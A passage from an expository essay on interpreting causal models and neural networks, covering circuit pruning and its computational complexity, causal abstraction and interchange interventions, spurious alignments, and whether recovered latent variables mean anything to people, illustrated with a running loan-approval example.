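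Testing combinations would catch more of them, but a graph of 310 nodes has 47,895 pairs and about 4.9 million triples. Mueller also suggests switching on inactive nodes. In the bottle example, starting with no rocks and adding only Suzy's would show that her rock is enough to break the bottle.

Mazur and colleagues found that two changes to the image generator had a much larger effect together than either had alone. They wanted it to draw a cat when the prompt asked for a dog. Suppressing the dog features produced a cat in 1 of 36 images (about 3%), and reversing a feature that appeared to suppress cats produced none. Making both changes produced a cat in 36% of images. The strengths of the changes also differed between tests, so combining them may not explain the whole increase, but testing each change alone would have given little hint of the result.

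### How much of the graph to keep

Every pruning method needs a rule for what to leave out. The original graph of how Pythia 70M continues numbered lists kept only nodes that directly affected the prediction, so it left out the causes of the node that promotes the next item.

To find those causes, Mueller looked for whatever changed that node's activity, instead of whatever changed the prediction. This revealed a chain of nodes that respond to punctuation, in addition to the nodes that detect numbers. The first nodes respond to all commas, the next only to commas in lists of numbers, and the last to the commas and items of such lists. The new graph also showed that the node Mueller was studying responds mainly to sequences of numbers, which could help someone judge where the ability will carry over.

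Each added node has causes of its own, so a graph that kept every local cause would soon be unreadable. Mueller thinks how many to keep depends on the graph's purpose. Someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs needs at least some local causes, while someone who only wants to edit the model may not need any.

### Finding the smallest graph that works

We could avoid this choice by having a computer find the smallest part of the network that is enough to produce its output. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how difficult this is for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of most language models. They call a set of connected neurons a circuit. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is turned off.

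| Problem | What the computer has to do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit, one input | Find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on that input | NP-complete |
| Sufficient circuit, all inputs | Find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on every possible input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Circuit ablation, one input | Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
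| Necessary circuit | Find at most k neurons that include at least one member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Circuit robustness, one input | Decide whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete, but manageable if the set is small |

If a problem is NP-complete, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method always finds one in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which is an open question. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult. In a coNP-complete problem, the computer can quickly check a counterexample, such as a group of neurons whose removal changes the output. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking one circuit means ruling out a failure on every possible input.

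The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow. It also remains if we accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one, because Adolfi and colleagues rule out five standard kinds of approximation for sufficient circuits.

These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. For a single input, researchers can still translate the search into a well-studied logic problem that has good practical solvers.

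An easier problem is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, but may also contain many that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for finding one. They think this explains why a popular method, which removes components one at a time, produces interesting circuits that are often larger than necessary.

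Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example that shows how one-at-a-time removal can fail. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and feed six nodes:

- v₁ copies x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match
- v₆ is always 0

The output is 1 if an odd number of these nodes are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output always equals x₂.

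Someone who removes one node at a time can delete v₆, but the search then stops at five nodes because removing any of them changes the output for some input. Yet v₁ alone reproduces the output perfectly. So do v₂ and v₄ together, though neither is enough by itself, and this circuit has no node in common with the first. A reader who saw only v₁ would think that the network copies x₂, while one who saw only v₂ and v₄ would think that it compares the inputs and then uses x₁ to undo the comparison.

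Hadad and colleagues prove that removing nodes one at a time leaves no superfluous nodes if adding nodes to a working circuit can never stop it from working. The example breaks this condition because adding v₂ to v₁ changes the output. They show how to meet the condition with a stricter test of whether a circuit works. The circuit must match the network over a continuous range of inputs, and for every combination of values that the omitted nodes could have across a range at least as wide. The guarantee also needs a technical assumption about how those values combine.

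One way to approach the smallest circuit is to look for "blocking sets", groups of nodes from which every working circuit must include at least one member. The smallest set of nodes that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest working circuit. Finding it is another NP-complete problem, but existing solvers can often solve it in practice.

Experiments suggest that small circuits can be fragile. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, circuits chosen by testing sample inputs had about 13 neurons on average, but only 19% stayed close to the network's output under all small changes to those inputs. Circuits that passed a mathematical check covering all of those changes had about 16 neurons, and all of them held up. The check took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for testing samples, and current tools can't apply it to the largest models.

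### Does a larger model need a worse explanation?

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that the problem gets steadily worse as models grow. Researchers have repeatedly found that too much information overwhelms the people who receive an explanation, which limits how much an explanation can contain. Models have no similar limit, so as they grow, an explanation of the same kind has to leave out a larger share of the computation. Pictures can sometimes convey more than text, but they raise the limit without removing it.

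The argument is convincing for anyone who wants a full account of the computation. It's less convincing for someone with a particular question, because the omitted detail may be irrelevant to it. Sarkar gives the example of an employee who explains being late by saying that the bus was cancelled. The employee leaves out almost everything that happened in their brain, but the explanation is no worse. Similarly, if the lender replaced its short rule with a network of a billion weights that made the same decisions, "Savings of 40 would have been enough" would be just as accurate.

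Larger models usually do more complicated things than the models they replace, so short explanations may not always be possible. Sarkar expects some predictions to have no satisfactory explanation, and suggests that users may need a new way to specify which part of a very large model they are asking about.

### Querying a graph instead of reading it

A defender of the causal view can take this suggestion further and argue that the size of the graph is a problem for the computer, not for the person. People look up a route on a road map without reading the whole map. In the same way, an applicant could ask what would happen with savings of 40, and software could run the equations and return a one-line answer.

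This reply works well for questions about what a specified change would do, since the computer only has to run the model again. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, the sum 36 + 59 and reversed the features that represent a number ending in 6. The answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, which fits their finding that the model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately. A reader can learn this from one experiment without studying the whole graph.

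Adolfi and colleagues also want circuits to be "efficiently queriable", but their results show that some natural questions take a lot of computation to answer. An applicant might ask which facts in their file were enough to cause the refusal, whatever the rest of it contained. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer. Trying every combination is feasible with two inputs but not with hundreds.

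The work on image generators shows that people can use a graph after reading only part of it. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and inspected only 50 to 100 nodes in each. They tried, among other things, to correct the generator's tendency to give objects their usual colours, such as drawing a red stop sign when the prompt specifies a white one. Suppressing the main feature for red fixed only a minority of images. When they also suppressed three features they had found in the graph, the generator produced the requested colour in at least 26 of 30 images for each of three prompts.

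Useful features could also be found without the graph. In a larger test with eight prompts, features from the graph gave the right colour in 82% of images. Features chosen only because they tended to be active at the same time as the main feature did so in 77%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The graph's clearer benefit was that its features ruined the object less often, in 14% of images against 22%.

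A person querying the graph also has to know what to ask. Ameisen and colleagues found that a model can have "can't answer" features that switch off when it recognises a name. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so these are missing when the model does answer. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". Someone who had only the Jordan graph, and no reason to suspect such a mechanism, would not have known to ask about it.

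## Replacing a large causal graph with a smaller one

Pruning makes a graph smaller by deleting nodes. Another approach, called causal abstraction, is to build a new, smaller causal model whose variables summarise the original ones, and to check that both models respond to interventions in the same way. Beckers and Halpern developed much of the theory in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). They considered it directly relevant to explainable AI because people often have a causal model but find it too complicated to understand.

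### What the two models must share

The loan model is small already, but we can make it smaller. For our applicant, income is 25 + 0.5 × age and savings are 0.5 × income + 5. Suppose we replace both with a single variable called funds, equal to income + 2 × savings. The new model is:

- funds = 60 + age
- the lender approves if funds are 120 or more

At 30 the applicant has funds of 90, and at 40 they have funds of 100, the same as their scores in the original model. The models also match under intervention. Setting income to 50 and savings to 35 in the original gives a score of 50 + 70 = 120, and setting funds to 120 in the small model gives the same approval.

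Rubenstein and colleagues defined this kind of match in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) and called it an exact transformation. It uses two translations. The translation τ turns a state of the large model L into a state of the small model H, and ω turns an intervention i on L into an intervention on H. The transformation is exact if

τ(Solve(L, i)) = Solve(H, ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers, where Solve means working out the values of all the variables. In other words, we can intervene on the large model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the small model, and the answer will be the same.

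*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match doesn't show where the large model represents each variable of the small one. Beckers and Halpern's "constructive" abstraction adds this by sorting the large model's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the small model, plus a leftover group that the small model ignores. The value of each small-model variable depends only on its own group. In the loan example, income and savings form the group for funds.

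A constructive abstraction translates only interventions on whole groups of variables. If a relative's gift raises our applicant's savings to 35 and leaves their income alone, only half of the group changes, so the small model has no matching intervention. Although the small model is exact, the applicant can't use it directly to find out what would happen if they saved more. They need the larger model to work out that their funds would be 110.

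Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that three operations are enough to build any such grouping: ignoring variables, merging variables, and merging values. The funds variable uses the last two. It merges income with savings, then treats some different combinations as the same value. For example, an income of 40 with savings of 25 gives funds of 90, and so does an income of 50 with savings of 20.

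### Swap tests

We derived the funds equation by algebra, but this is rarely possible for a neural network. Researchers instead guess a small model and test it. The 2021 paper *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applied Beckers and Halpern's definitions to this task.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher suspects that it adds the first two and then the third, so the small model is S = a + b, output = S + c. The researcher also has a guess about which part of the network holds S. The test is an interchange intervention, or swap:

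1. Run both models on a base input, (1, 2, 3). In the small model S is 3, and both models output 6.
2. Run both on a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the small model S is now 9. Record this value, and record the activity in the part of the network that supposedly holds S.
3. Run both on the base input again, but insert the recorded values. The small model outputs 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12.

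If the network still outputs 6, the chosen part had no effect. If it outputs 15, that part probably carried the whole sum.

One swap is not enough to test whether a researcher has found S in the network, because the wrong part can also give the predicted answer. A network might add b and c first, and a researcher might mistake the part holding b + c for S. The source input gives 5 + 6 = 11, and inserting this into the base run gives 1 + 11 = 12, which is the predicted answer. A source input of (4, 5, 9) would expose the mistake, because the small model would still output 12 but the network would output 1 + 14 = 15.

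Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which *PLOT* (2026) defines as the fraction of base and source pairs on which the two models' outputs agree. When the output is yes or no and both answers are equally common, guessing would score about 50%.

Swaps can reveal errors that ordinary inputs don't. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. One unit holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, or 0 if it doesn't. Another holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, or 0 if it doesn't, and a third holds the sum of the two numbers. The output is half the units' total. The paper reduces this network to a model in which a single yes/no variable represents whether the first number is larger and determines which number to output.

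The small model gives the right output for every input, but its output can differ from the network's after a swap. With (1, 3) as the base and (6, 1) as the source, the source's "yes" makes the small model output the first base number, 1. In the network, the first two units take the values 5 and 0 from the source, while the third keeps the base sum of 4, so the output is (5 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 4.5. The paper presents the yes/no model as a constructive abstraction, but it isn't exact, because the network uses the size of the difference as well as its direction.

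An imperfect match may still be useful, and there are several ways to measure its error. Geiger and colleagues consider a model that adds numbers after rounding them down to a multiple of ten, and compare its answer with the true sum rounded down in the same way. For 17 + 25, the model's answer is 30 and the rounded sum is 40. The error is 10 when the final digits add up to ten or more, and zero otherwise. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, so the average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed using the largest error, which suits someone who needs a guarantee about every case. The swap score is an average, so a high score can hide a rare kind of input on which the small model is always wrong.

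### Finding the matching part

The researcher in the addition example knew where to look for S. In a trained network, the information may be spread across units that also carry other information. Suppose the network has two hidden units:

- h₁ = 0.8S + 0.6c
- h₂ = 0.8c − 0.6S
- output = 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂

This network adds correctly, but swapping h₁ between our original inputs gives 15.24 and swapping h₂ gives 5.76, so neither unit holds S. We can recover S by rotating the coordinates, since S = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ and c = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. If we set S to 9, keep c at 3 and rotate back, h₁ becomes 9, h₂ becomes −3, and the output is 12.6 − 0.6 = 12.

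Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the method rotates the activity from the base and source runs, swaps the chosen part, rotates back and lets the network finish. The search keeps the network and the small model fixed and adjusts only the rotation, step by step, to bring the network's output after a swap closer to the small model's. Researchers then calculate the score on pairs held back from the search.

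*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network trained on a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The network receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A smaller causal model of the task judges whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two judgments. Earlier researchers could not match this model to groups of the network's units, but rotating the coordinates of the network's activations was enough to reveal the match.

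### Merging the nodes of a measured graph

Analysts often know the arrows in a graph of measured variables, such as the loan graph, but not the equations. They can still make the graph smaller by merging nodes, but they need to know which causal conclusions still hold afterward.

*Causal DAG Summarization* (Zeng, Cafarella and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cloud database with 12 variables, including the number of tables in a query and the time taken to run it. A person checking the graph would have to consider 66 pairs of variables, while a summary with five nodes has only ten pairs. A general-purpose program for summarising graphs produced loops, which make it impossible to say which node affects which.

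Their method merges two nodes at a time and gives the new node all the arrows of the old ones. It never merges two nodes if a directed path of two or more arrows connects them, because this would create a loop. In the loan graph, for example, we can't merge income with the loan, since savings lie on a path between them. Only three pairs can merge:

| Nodes merged | Summary | Arrows the merge implicitly adds | What we can no longer conclude |
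|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, loan | age → income → {savings, loan} | None | Nothing about independence |
| Income, savings | age → {income, savings} → loan | age → savings | Age affects savings only through income |
| Age, income | {age, income} → savings, {age, income} → loan, savings → loan | age → savings, age → loan | Age affects savings and the loan only through income |

A missing arrow in a causal graph implies that some variables are independent once we know others. After we merge variables into groups, we can't tell which members of a group an arrow applies to, so we have to allow for all of them. Zeng and colleagues' main result, reflected in the third column, is a proof that a summary graph supports exactly the same independence conclusions as a graph of the original variables with all of these possible arrows drawn in.

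Every independence we can read from the summary therefore holds in the original graph, but merging removes some of the original ones. The do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from observational data, also remains valid for whole merged nodes. However, an analyst may have to adjust for more variables than necessary, and may no longer be able to estimate some effects that they could estimate with the original graph. A summary can also be correct even if the original graph was missing an arrow, provided that the merge adds it.

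One summary of a graph is better than another if it implies all the other's independences and more. Some pairs can't be ranked this way, because each summary implies an independence that the other doesn't. Finding the best summary of a given size is NP-hard, so the researchers use a faster method that merges nodes repeatedly, each time choosing the merge that adds the fewest arrows. They tested it against three existing methods on six datasets and reported that its summaries gave reliable causal estimates and were robust to errors in the original graph.

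For a three-node summary of the loan graph, this method would merge savings with the loan. That merge preserves every independence and would suit an auditor who only wants to know how age affects the decision. But the applicant would lose the arrow from savings to the loan, which may be the most useful one in the graph. Zeng and colleagues let users limit merging to variables with related meanings, so a user could choose to merge income with savings instead. The user has to supply the measure of relatedness, because the graph doesn't contain one.

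A merged graph still has no equations. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) defines constructive abstraction over clusters of variables, where a function calculates each cluster's value from its members. In the loan example, the merged node {income, savings} is a cluster, and the formula for funds calculates its value.

### When almost any small model fits

Several small models can fit the same system. Suppose a network keeps separate copies of a, b and c and adds all three in one step. If we replace the copies of a and b together with those from another input, the network passes every test for a model that first computes S = a + b. It would also pass every test for a model that adds b and c first, or a and c. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the network adds its inputs in a particular order.

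Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the problem becomes extreme if we allow more complicated maps than rotations. They prove that any small model that performs a task fits any network perfectly, under five conditions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
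- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the small model's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mostly on the second and third conditions. If each input leaves a distinct pattern in a layer, a complicated enough map can identify the network's input from that pattern. If each output also has some pattern that leads to it, the map can put the network into a state that produces the answer the small model requires, much as a lookup table would.

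These conditions exclude some networks. If a layer holds only a and b + c, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) look identical in that layer, so no map could recover S, which is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second. But Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are reasonable for language models. They also prove that, if we ignore rounding, the second condition almost always holds before training in transformers, the usual type of language model.

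They also tested whether a computer could find such maps in practice. In one experiment, a language model reads about two people, one giving something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The small model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. Using a reversible neural network as the map, the researchers achieved a perfect score on untrained Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned the small model with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that couldn't do the task. When they used rotations as the map, the score came close to perfect only for the fully trained larger model.

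On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex maps scored more than 80% on networks with random weights. But another small model, which copies the first object before calculating the answer, stayed at about 50% even with the complex maps. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, but the search didn't find one.

### Replies to the objection

Sutter and colleagues provide part of a reply themselves. A map they tested scored low on sentences with names it had not seen in training. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a known set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new cases. Testing on new names, topics and sentence forms should therefore expose many spurious matches.

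In their 2025 reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They deliberately define implementation minimally, so that a network implements a small model whenever some map gives the right results under intervention, however strange the map is. A good explanation, they argue, also has to help people predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training, and it should suit those people's goals and limitations. They cite evidence that finding causal variables with linear maps helps predict how models handle altered tasks, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

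This is a good reply, but if almost every small model passes with some map, passing is weak evidence about the network. Most of the evidence has to come from the simplicity of the map and its success on new cases, and researchers have no agreed way to trade simplicity against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to an older, unresolved debate about probes, small models that researchers train to read information from a network's activity. A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned.

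The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. The general theorem then no longer applies, but the search would miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. The restriction also isn't a complete safeguard. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a deliberately absurd rule, that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". A competent English model has no such rule, but alignment search with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a variable in the model Pythia 1B that seemed to implement it.

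The map had combined two unrelated directions in the model's activity. One separates masculine from feminine subjects, and the other makes a plural verb more or less likely. Under the map, a swap that changes the gender also moves the activity along the plural direction. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that suitable linear maps exist whenever the two directions separate the cases clearly enough, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

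The gender rule is implausible as an explanation, but the same thing happened with a plausible one. The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it might use a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not reveal such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps did. Erasing the two directions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average.

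So the supposed carry variable could control the answer, but the model could add almost as well without it. The small drop in performance isn't conclusive, because backup components may have taken over, and Llama may still represent the carry in some non-linear form. Besides inserting values, researchers can use erasure as a practical check, by removing the variable and seeing whether the model still performs the task.

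### Part of causal modelling or a separate stage?

In all these tests, somebody had to propose the small model first. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) observes that in causal abstraction the researcher supplies the interpretable model, then either tests it against a network or trains a network to follow it. The definitions don't help much in choosing that model. Rubenstein and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a 'correct' model" and offer no criterion for choosing between exact transformations. The definitions even count a large graph as an exact abstraction of itself, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes "is not very useful".

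There is a good case for treating abstraction as part of causal modelling. The small model is also an SCM, and interventions determine whether it is right. For example, the yes/no model of the larger of two numbers is easy to read but fails its swap test. Choosing variables is also a normal part of building any causal model. "Income" in the loan graph already combines many payments, and whoever drew the graph chose that level of detail. A defender of the causal view can therefore say that someone who cannot use one causal model of a system needs a different one.

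In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues write that researchers already know the detailed causes of a neural network's behaviour, but that people can't understand the network from them. Abstraction should be a separate stage because it needs information that these details don't contain, such as which concepts people use and which questions they want to ask. For example, merging savings with the loan preserves every independence, and the funds model matches the original exactly, but neither helps an applicant who wants to know what would happen if they saved more.

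Both sides can agree that checking a small model is causal work, but they disagree about whether proposing models and choosing between those that pass is too. For a neural network, it makes sense to call proposing and choosing a separate stage, because engineers have the complete causal graph before they start. The boundary is less clear for a graph of the world, where researchers usually have to choose the variables before they can look for the arrows between them.

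## Why a correctly recovered latent variable may mean nothing to a person

A lender can record every variable in the loan graph, but in many systems nobody has measured the variables that matter. A photograph, for example, records only pixels. Changing one pixel is rarely a meaningful intervention, but moving or recolouring the object in the photograph is. Causal representation learning tries to learn such latent variables, and the arrows between them, from data. Some of its methods come with a proof that they recover the true variables, but a person may still have no idea what those variables are.

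### Learning variables that nobody measured

Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, describe the usual set-up. An observation x, such as an image or the activity of thousands of genes in a cell, comes from a small number of latent variables z:

x = f(z) + ε

Here f is an unknown function, which researchers usually estimate with a neural network, and ε is noise. The latent variables also affect one another, in the simplest case through linear equations like those for income and savings:

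z = Az + ν

Each non-zero entry in the matrix A represents an arrow in the latent graph, and ν holds the background factors. The task is to work out f, z and A from the observations.

A model can produce realistic data without recovering the true latent variables. Moran and Aragam point out that generative AI has advanced remarkably without solving this problem, because models with completely different internal mechanisms can produce identical data. Researchers who want the true variables therefore need identifiability, which means the data and assumptions leave only one possible answer, up to stated ambiguities.

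A small example shows how identifiability can fail. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, which have a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We observe only

- x₁ = 3z₁ + z₂
- x₂ = z₁ − z₂

Now define u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Each has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables. We can write the same observations as

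- x₁ = 2√2 u₁ + √2 u₂
- x₂ = √2 u₂

Both descriptions give x₁ a variance of 10, x₂ a variance of 2, and the pair a covariance of 2. A normal distribution has no other features that could separate them, so more data would not help. But in one causal graph both latent variables affect x₂, and in the other only u₂ does. A rotation by 45 degrees (with a change of sign) turns z into u, and any other angle would also work, so infinitely many pairs of latent variables fit the data.

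### An impossibility result and some ways around it

In the 2010s, many researchers hoped neural networks could find the true factors behind images without labels. They wanted "disentangled" representations, in which each learned variable follows one factor, such as colour or size. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning such representations without labels requires further assumptions.

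"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" proves that for any two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density, there are infinitely many reversible functions g for which g(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere a change in any one true variable changes every component of g(z). We therefore can't tell from the data whether z or g(z) is the true set of variables. This holds even if the variables aren't normal. With two uniform variables, for instance, we can stretch each one's scale until its distribution is normal, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching.

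Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. They thought the goal might still be reachable, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but they asked researchers to state what structure they were assuming.

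Researchers have several ways to remove the ambiguity:

- They can assume that the latent variables are independent and not normal, and that the data depend on them linearly. This leaves only the order and scale of the variables unknown. The result is older than the impossibility theorem, and it fails if even two of the variables are normal.
- They can assume that each latent variable has at least two "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone.
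- They can assume that few of the latent variables affect one another. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) uses an assumption of this kind for concepts in language models, which it follows over a sequence of text.
- They can add data from experiments. Biologists, for example, can switch off particular genes and measure the activity of all the others.

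Suppose an experiment raises z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ alone. Then x₁ rises by 3 and x₂ by 1. In the other description, u₁ and u₂ both rise by 1/√2. We can therefore reject u₁ and u₂, but only if we know that the experiment changed just one latent variable.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the guarantee. If Z* are the true variables and Z the learned ones, then

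Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j))

where π is a reordering and each ψⱼ is a reversible function of one variable. In other words, each learned variable is one of the true variables, but in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. The scale may also be uneven, so that a method recovers the logarithm of income instead of income. A weaker guarantee recovers only blocks of variables, and the variables within a block may remain mixed together.

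As Moran and Aragam note, identifying the latent variables doesn't by itself identify the arrows between them.

### A variable without a name

Suppose a lender has only a list of the payments into and out of each applicant's account. A method finds two latent variables, and a theorem guarantees that they are the true ones in the sense above. For our applicant, their values are −0.3 and 1.2. The theorem doesn't establish that either variable is income. One might instead be how regularly the applicant's employer pays. Even if one of them is income, the theorem doesn't determine which one, or whether a higher number means more income or less.

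This problem is easy to overlook because researchers often start by assuming that the true variables are meaningful. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) describes causal representation learning as generally assuming that human-interpretable latent variables produce the data. The uniqueness proofs don't depend on this assumption, so they would work just as well for variables that meant nothing to anyone.

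Joshi and colleagues also stress that what can be recovered depends on how the data vary. One method they discuss compares pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts, and provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them, and the variable it finds is a mixture for which we have no ordinary word.

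Joshi and colleagues accept that people may need new words for some of the structure they find. They also warn against reading human concepts into that structure, as researchers do when they label arbitrary clusters of words. Labeling the features of a neural network carries the same risk.

### Alignment with a particular person's concepts

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines a machine's variables as interpretable if the machine and a specific person can use them to communicate. For example, the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but would mean nothing to most patients.

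Their account distinguishes between the factors that generate the data, the machine's variables, and the person's own concepts. The person's concepts need not match the generating factors. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people don't understand, but anyone with normal colour vision can use the concept of redness. A colour-blind person may be unable to distinguish some of the wavelengths that produced a picture. In such cases, a method that perfectly recovered the generating factors would not have recovered the concepts the person uses.

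Marconato and colleagues explain alignment by imagining that the person has a knob for each of their concepts and can watch the machine's variables while turning it. If the person can work out which variable goes with which knob, they can transfer the concept's name to the variable. In the simplest case, where turning one knob doesn't move the others, alignment has two conditions:

- No mixing: each machine variable depends on only one of the person's concepts. As long as that concept keeps its value, changing the others has no effect on the variable.
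- Consistent direction: as the concept increases, the machine variable on average always rises or always falls.

They prove that the no-mixing condition is equivalent to disentanglement. Disentanglement is not enough to make a machine variable understandable, because the variable can still depend on a concept in an arbitrarily complicated way. Suppose a machine sorts savings into five bands and codes them, from lowest to highest, as 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The code depends only on savings and loses no information about the band, but an applicant told that their code had gone from 1 to 4 would not know whether they had moved up or down.

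For continuous variables, the usual identifiability guarantee is stronger than this. If ψⱼ is continuous and invertible, it must either always rise or always fall, so each learned variable meets both conditions. But it meets them relative to the true factors, so such a theorem makes a variable interpretable only to someone who already thinks in terms of those factors.

The account also covers concepts that affect one another. Someone who knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour would expect a variable called "temperature" to affect one called "colour" in a similar way. If the machine's causal model has no arrow between them, the names will mislead that person, even if each variable matches its concept on its own.

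### Concept leakage

A variable can also carry information that its name does not suggest. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers train a network to report the shape and size of simple white figures on a black background, using correct labels for both, and then freeze it. They then try to predict from those reports whether each figure is nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. Shape and size should be useless for this, but the prediction is more accurate than chance because information about position has leaked into the variables. In one version, every figure in the training images was at the centre, so the network had never learned to keep position separate.

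Leakage can be measured as the difference in average log-likelihood between the best predictor that can use the concepts and the best predictor that can't. Aligned variables provably have no leakage. Leakage matters for explanations because someone who hears that a decision depended on "shape" will not suspect that it also depended on position. Checking the labels may not reveal this, since a network can report every shape correctly and still leak.

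Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment guarantees understanding. A person may still misread an explanation because they are distracted or have too much to take in. Alignment also does not have to be perfect, since people often communicate well without quite agreeing on what their words mean. The framework is theoretical, and the paper does not test whether people understand aligned variables better. Whether a relationship is simple enough also depends on the person, so only user studies could establish it.

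Alignment also requires labels from the person who will receive the explanation, or from someone who shares their concepts. Marconato and colleagues estimate that translating a machine's variables into ten independent yes/no concepts could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples. If the variables are already aligned, about ten interventions would be enough, one for each concept.

### Which actions count as interventions?

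A good name tells a person what a variable is. To use a causal model, the person also needs to know which real actions correspond to changing that variable in the model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) calls this correspondence an interpretation and argues that researchers often leave it unstated.

A dialogue between Omar and Sofia illustrates the problem. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will stay the same. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until one sets B to 5 without affecting A, and Sofia takes this as confirmation. But she accepts an action as the right intervention only if the result matches her prediction,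 so her test could not have shown that B causes A.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity is hard to avoid. They consider four requirements, each of which sounds reasonable:

- If an action has exactly the effect that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
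- An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates dependencies that the graph rules out.

Any interpretation that meets all four requirements is circular for every action that changes the distribution of the variables, so every model that fits the passive data passes every experiment, whichever way its arrows point. To make a model testable, researchers must drop at least one requirement. They might, for example, count only the simplest way of making a change. In a study of how smoking affects the heart, this would exclude participants who started exercising hard when they started smoking.

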